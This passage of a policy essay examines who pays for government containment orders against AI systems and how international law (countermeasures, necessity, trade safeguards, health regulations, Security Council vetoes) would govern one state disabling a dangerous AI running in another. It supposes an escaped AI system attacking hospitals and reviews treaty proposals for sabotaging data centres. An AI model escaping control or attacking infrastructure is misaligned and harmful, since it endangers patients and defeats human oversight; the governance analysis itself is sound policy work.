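Excluding the developer saves $12 million and removes most of its moral hazard. The cap saves another $6 million, but all of it comes from the unrelated firms, which have the best commercial claim. Paying every firm a fixed share of its proven loss might be a better way to save money. For culled poultry, the World Bank has recommended paying between 75 and 90 per cent of market value, enough to encourage reporting while leaving farmers with some of the risk. At 80 per cent, the bystanders would receive $20.8 million.

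The public's claims average $400, so a flat payment would be cheaper than asking 10,000 people for receipts. Deaths need separate treatment because, at the value of $10 million per life used earlier, the loss from one patient killed by the shutdown would exceed the losses of all the developer's customers combined.

### Who should provide the money

Private insurance would cover little of this claim today. Sotomayor points out that homeowners' policies generally exclude damage by the government. Standard American business policies cover some official closures, but usually only after damage to nearby property and a wait of 72 hours, so a three-day shutdown would usually go uncovered. Cyber insurance may also have gaps. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost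 $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it.

A legislature could require insurers to offer cover for losses from containment orders and agree to pay the largest losses itself. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of 2001, and capped the losses that insurers and the government share at $100 billion a year. Insurers would have a reason to check that their customers kept backups, but they might struggle to price the cover because there have been hardly any containment orders.

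A fund paid for by developers puts the cost on the industry that creates the danger. American nuclear law combines such a fund with insurance. Operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. AI developers could pay into a fund each year and owe an extra contribution after a large incident, with higher rates for companies whose systems had already needed containment.

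If five developers with combined revenue of $200 billion paid 0.1 per cent a year, the fund would collect $200 million, enough to pay bystanders in full for seven data-centre claims like the one above. A national internet shutdown would exhaust that amount in less than half an hour. The fund therefore suits orders against one model or building, and the treasury would have to decide how much to pay for anything larger. The statute should set the limit on treasury payments in advance, because legislators are likely to be less generous once they know the total.

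The government should pay bystanders first, then recover the money from the developer if the developer's negligence caused the incident. Otherwise a small firm might have to wait for a lawsuit about the cause of the failure, or get nothing because the developer had gone bankrupt. Under Section 706's rule on early payment, if the government offered the bystanders $20.8 million, it would pay $15.6 million straight away, and the bystanders could argue about the rest while their businesses were still open.

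## How the same limits work when several states act together

A government can compensate its own people for a shutdown, but much of the damage may occur abroad. The June 2026 directive cut off access to Fable 5 for Anthropic's users worldwide, most of whom had no vote in the country that ordered it. The reverse problem arises when a dangerous AI system runs in another country, whose government may refuse to act, act too slowly or not know the system is there.

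Most of the bodies that enforce limits within a state have no equivalent between states. No parliament can refuse to renew a measure, and no one has a general power to declare that an international emergency has ended. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish fishing boat, the *Estai*, on the high seas, saying this was necessary to stop overfishing. Spain sued, and more than three years later the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

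### The default rules

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the rules that apply when states haven't agreed on anything more specific. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

The other state's consent is the simplest excuse for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Without it, a state may be able to justify its act as a countermeasure, which means breaking an obligation in response to another state's breach. Articles 49 to 53 limit countermeasures tightly. A state may take them only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to make it comply. It must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures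 may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end as soon as the other state complies.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate, but in a different sense from the domestic four-step test. Article 51 compares the countermeasure with the injury the state has suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. The two need not match exactly. In a 1978 arbitration over air routes, American restrictions cost French airlines more than the original French action had cost their competitor, and the tribunal still accepted them, according to a commentary published by the United Nations. But in 1997 the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, by diverting most of the water in their shared stretch of the Danube.

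The other possible excuse is necessity, under Article 25. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Under Article 27, even a successful plea leaves open whether the state must pay for the damage, and the state must meet its original obligation again once the necessity has passed.

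### State A switches off servers in state B

Suppose an AI system is attacking hospitals in state A from a commercial data centre in state B, whose government did not launch it. A's security agency breaks into the servers remotely and disables them. Many governments would regard this as a violation of B's sovereignty. Britain has said that international law contains no separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, so it might not consider this a breach. If there is a breach, A's legal position depends on which excuse it can use.

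| A's excuse | Would it work? | When A must stop | Payment to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, within the limits B set | When the consent ends | Whatever they agreed |
| Countermeasure | Only if B broke an obligation to A | When B complies | Left open, though B's breach weakens its claim |
| Necessity | Only if A had no other way and B's essential services were safe | When the danger has passed | Left open |
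| None | No | At once | Full, including proven lost profits |

Consent is the safest basis for A to act on, and it lets B set its own safeguards. For example, B could agree that A may disable twelve named servers for 48 hours. A would then be acting unlawfully if it disabled a thirteenth or continued past the 48 hours. States could agree on such terms in a playbook before any incident, which would save time during one.

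A countermeasure is much harder to justify, because B has to have done something wrong. A private company's actions don't count as B's unless B directed them or later adopted them as its own. B might still be at fault if it knew about the attack, could have stopped it and did nothing. The ICJ held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, though governments disagree about how far that duty applies online. If A warned B promptly, B might shut the system down itself, and if B refused, A's legal case would be stronger.

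A also bears the risk of blaming the wrong state. In the RAND exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack, Smith and colleagues let about a week of game time pass before players learned who was behind it. If A had disabled servers during that week because it suspected B's intelligence service, its honest mistake would not have made the countermeasure lawful.

Article 51 also suits disputes over past wrongs better than it suits prevention. Suppose the system has cost A $10 million so far and threatens to cost it $5 billion. Read literally, the article requires A's response to be proportionate to the $10 million, although A could argue that the gravity of B's breach includes what might happen next.

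A state can plead necessity to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, but the conditions are strict. Disabling the servers must have been the only way to avert the danger, so the plea fails if State A could have phoned the data centre's operator and had them unplugged within an hour, even if that was less convenient. State A doesn't have to be certain about the danger, but it needs good evidence. The plea would probably also fail if the servers ran State B's ambulance service.

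The rule that a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency could matter most. If A's regulators had let a developer there run dangerous tests on the system without safeguards, B could argue that A had helped to cause the emergency. The contribution has to be substantial. Hungary lost its necessity plea in the dam case partly because it had contributed to the situation. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the states most able to act may also have the most trouble relying on the plea.

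The choice of excuse also affects compensation. The three-day data-centre closure in the previous section caused an estimated loss of $38 million. If A acted unlawfully, it would owe B the full loss that B could prove. If necessity excused the closure, the two governments would have to negotiate, and Article 27 does not require A to pay. Hungary accepted in the dam case that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. B could cite that as a precedent, but it doesn't settle the question. Whether or not A's conduct was excused, the claim would belong to B and not to the firms in the data centre.

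A lawful measure can also become unlawful if it lasts too long. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand. France later agreed to confine two of them to a Pacific island for three years, but removed both early. An arbitration tribunal accepted in 1990 that an urgent medical problem justified removing one of them without New Zealand's consent, but still found France in breach for failing to return him once that reason no longer applied. Similarly, if A finished searching the servers on day four and left them disabled until day thirty, the excuse would cover only the first four days.

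The rule is clear, but A would be the first to decide when day four had arrived. According to the United Nations record, a member of the Commission said during the drafting of the articles that "States were the first judges of lawfulness, regrettable as that might be". The ICJ has held that a state pleading necessity is not the only judge of its own case, but this helps B only if a court can hear the dispute.

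States have written better rules after one emergency. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain gave no legal justification, and no state protested. A 1969 convention lets a coastal state intervene against such a ship on the high seas. The state must normally consult the ship's home country first, keep its measures proportionate to the actual or threatened damage, and stop once it has achieved its purpose. It must pay for any damage caused by going further than reasonably necessary, and disputes go to conciliation and then arbitration. An AI treaty could copy almost all of these rules, though governments will resist intervention in their data centres more strongly than intervention against a wreck on the high seas.

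### Import restrictions with a final date

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards has the strictest time limits of the international systems considered here. A "safeguard" is a temporary restriction that protects an industry from a sudden rise in imports. It may last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and developing countries get two more. If it is due to last more than a year, the government must ease it at regular intervals. After it ends, the government must normally wait as long as the restriction lasted, with a minimum of two years, before restricting the same product again. A similar waiting period would stop Indian officials from following one internet suspension immediately with another, as they can now.

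The country imposing a safeguard must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, usually in the form of lower tariffs on other goods. If they can't agree, the exporting countries may raise their own tariffs to a similar extent, though they sometimes have to wait three years. Either way, the firms that lost sales receive no payment.

The threat of retaliation has worked at least once. In March 2002 President Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The WTO's appeal body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December. But the United States later blocked new appointments to the appeal body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

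Final dates on trade safeguards have a mixed record. American tariffs on imported washing machines expired on schedule in February 2023, after five years. The European Union's steel safeguards began in July 2018 and could not run beyond June 2026. Eight months before that date, the European Commission proposed replacing them under other trade rules, with smaller quotas and a 50 per cent duty, twice the old rate. The safeguards would end on time, but steel would be more heavily protected than before. France similarly ended its state of emergency by moving the powers into ordinary law.

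Periods of years are far too long for AI containment. If state B retaliated against a server shutdown by withholding logs or chips from state A, both would find it harder to contain the system. A cash payment fixed in advance would work better than retaliation.

### Border closures during Covid-19

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, rely on notice and review rather than the retaliation used in trade law. A country may restrict travel more than the WHO recommends, unless a milder measure that is reasonably available would give the protection it wants. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell the WHO within 48 hours, explain its reasons and review the measure within three months. The regulations do not provide for compensation or penalties.

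Governments ignored much of this at the start of the pandemic. By 7 February 2020 the WHO had found 72 countries with travel restrictions, but only 23 (32 per cent) had reported them. These figures somewhat overstate the breaches, since not every restriction was severe enough to require a report, and they cover only the first weeks. By 20 April all 217 destinations that the UN's tourism agency monitored had restrictions. There seems to be no similar count of the three-month reviews, so it's hard to say whether they made any difference.

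The lack of compensation may also discourage countries from reporting incidents. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries quickly stopped flights from southern Africa, although the WHO had advised against it and the variant had already spread elsewhere. A country that discovers an escaped AI system in its data centres may likewise say nothing because it expects other countries to disconnect it. Paying countries that report early could make them less afraid to do so, as compensation seems to do for farmers with sick animals.

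The WHO's director-general declares the start and end of an international health emergency on the advice of an expert committee, and the WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed. He ended the Covid-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, but that decision didn't control national borders. Britain had dropped its travel rules in March 2022, while China kept compulsory quarantine for arrivals until January 2023. An international declaration that an AI system was safe would have just as little effect on national measures unless states had agreed to lift them in response.

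### The Security Council and its vetoes

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A veto can end a measure by blocking its renewal or prolong it by blocking its repeal, depending on whether the Council gave the measure an expiry date.

The UN Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date. France and Russia later wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to do so. The legal scholar David Caron had called this problem the "reverse veto" in 1993. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the government they targeted.

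Partly because of its experience with Iraq, the UN Security Council began to set end dates for sanctions. Its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea ran for twelve months from May 2000 and lapsed after the two countries made peace. But an end date lets any permanent member stop a measure by vetoing its renewal, even if every other member supports it. In August 2023 thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew sanctions connected with Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

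The sanctions on North Korea illustrate both rules. They began in 2006 and have no end date, so Russia can't remove them alone. The panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal every year, and Russia vetoed that in March 2024, so the sanctions continued without the panel. Russia had ended an international inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria the same way in 2017. For AI, an independent reviewer's mandate should therefore outlast the measure under review.

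The Council has found two ways round the veto. One applies to its sanctions on people linked to al-Qaeda, where an independent ombudsperson examines requests to be taken off the sanctions list. Under a rule the Council adopted in 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee doesn't appear to have overturned a recommendation.

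Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief got only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China don't accept that they did so lawfully.

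The UN Security Council doesn't compensate states that lose trade through sanctions on another state. The UN Charter only allows them to consult the Council about their economic problems, as twenty-one states did over the Iraq sanctions.

### What the AI proposals cover

Published proposals for international action on AI cover how to start a response more fully than how to end one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination. Loss of developer control is enough, even if no one has yet been harmed. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The case they classed as loss of control led only to an alert. None of the eight criteria covers how long a response should last, who should review it or who should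 pay.

Others mostly don't address the international side. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident involving distributed AI systems would almost certainly cross borders, and he lists international coordination among the things missing from his framework. Somani and colleagues' main recommendations include international coordination but no limits on it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that comes closest to covering the case of state A and state B. The treaty would ban the development of AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. If there were credible evidence that someone was breaking the ban, a member state could take "protective actions", including sabotaging computers and bombing data centres. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally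 a last resort. The clause targets people who build or deploy such a system, so it may not cover a less capable system that has escaped.

The draft includes several of the safeguards missing from H.R. 9917. The acting state must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, though it may delay the statement for security reasons. The state must stop when the treaty's members certify that the activity has ended, when they have verified the surrender or destruction of the equipment, or when the state itself decides that the threat is over, but the draft sets no end date. An executive council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate.

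The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to act, so each would help judge its own conduct. The draft's rules on protective actions and disputes provide no payment for bystanders. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified action. So if B had signed, it would give up its main means of pressure without being compensated for its losses.

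Finke (2026) focuses most on duration in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which concerns a long-term cap on the computing power used to train AI. Finke examined the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the terms cover a single state that wants to leave.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke rates it poorly as a measure of whether the danger has passed. Developers could also use the time to prepare for a burst of training afterwards, and lobbyists would know when to press governments.

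Finke also considers relaxing the cap after a period without AI incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could then stage an incident. Staging an incident would also prolong a containment measure that ended only after thirty days without one, and a competitor of the restricted company might do this. Finke proposes no compensation.

These treaties also let members leave after a notice period. Finke suggests four months, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires six, and Scher and colleagues require twelve. Such periods suit a long ban on development. But in an emergency lasting days, a state that gave notice because it objected to a measure would still be bound long after the measure had ended.

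### Expiry unless renewed, or a vote to stop

Within a state, an end date shifts the burden onto whoever wants to keep a measure. It does the same between states, but a veto makes the effect much stronger. Suppose each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to each renewal of a containment measure, and they decided independently. All five would agree 59 per cent of the time, so the measure would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. If the measure had no end date and each member had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to lift it, a vote to end it would fail 41 per cent of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and a government would be far less likely to vote for restrictions on a system built by a company from its own country.

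| Rule | Effect of one veto or objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The measure ends unless renewed | Ends it | Mali sanctions, 2023 |
| The measure continues until a vote ends it | Keeps it | Iraq sanctions, 1990 to 2003 |
| The measure ends on a reviewer's advice unless all object | Can't keep it, but can send the case to the Council | Al-Qaeda sanctions list |
| The measure returns unless a vote prevents it | Brings it back | Iran sanctions, 2025 |

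Where states hold vetoes, a measure with an end date could lapse and release a dangerous system because one government blocks renewal. A measure that lasts until states vote to end it could keep B's servers off for years because A won't admit that the danger has passed. The second risk seems worse where B never consented, because its people bear the losses and A has little reason to hurry. Such measures should have short terms, with renewal by a large majority of the states in the agreement and no vetoes. A technical body could examine the system and certify that it was contained, and the measure would then end early unless a similar majority objected, as with the al-Qaeda list.

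Powerful states may refuse to join an agreement in which others can outvote them. If a joint measure lapsed, state B could still keep the servers off under its own law. Something similar happened in 2023. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN aid route from Turkey into north-west Syria in July, and the route reopened in September with the Syrian government's permission, which Syria could limit or withdraw. B could limit or end its shutdown just as easily, but the decision would at least be made by the government that answers to the people whose servers are off.
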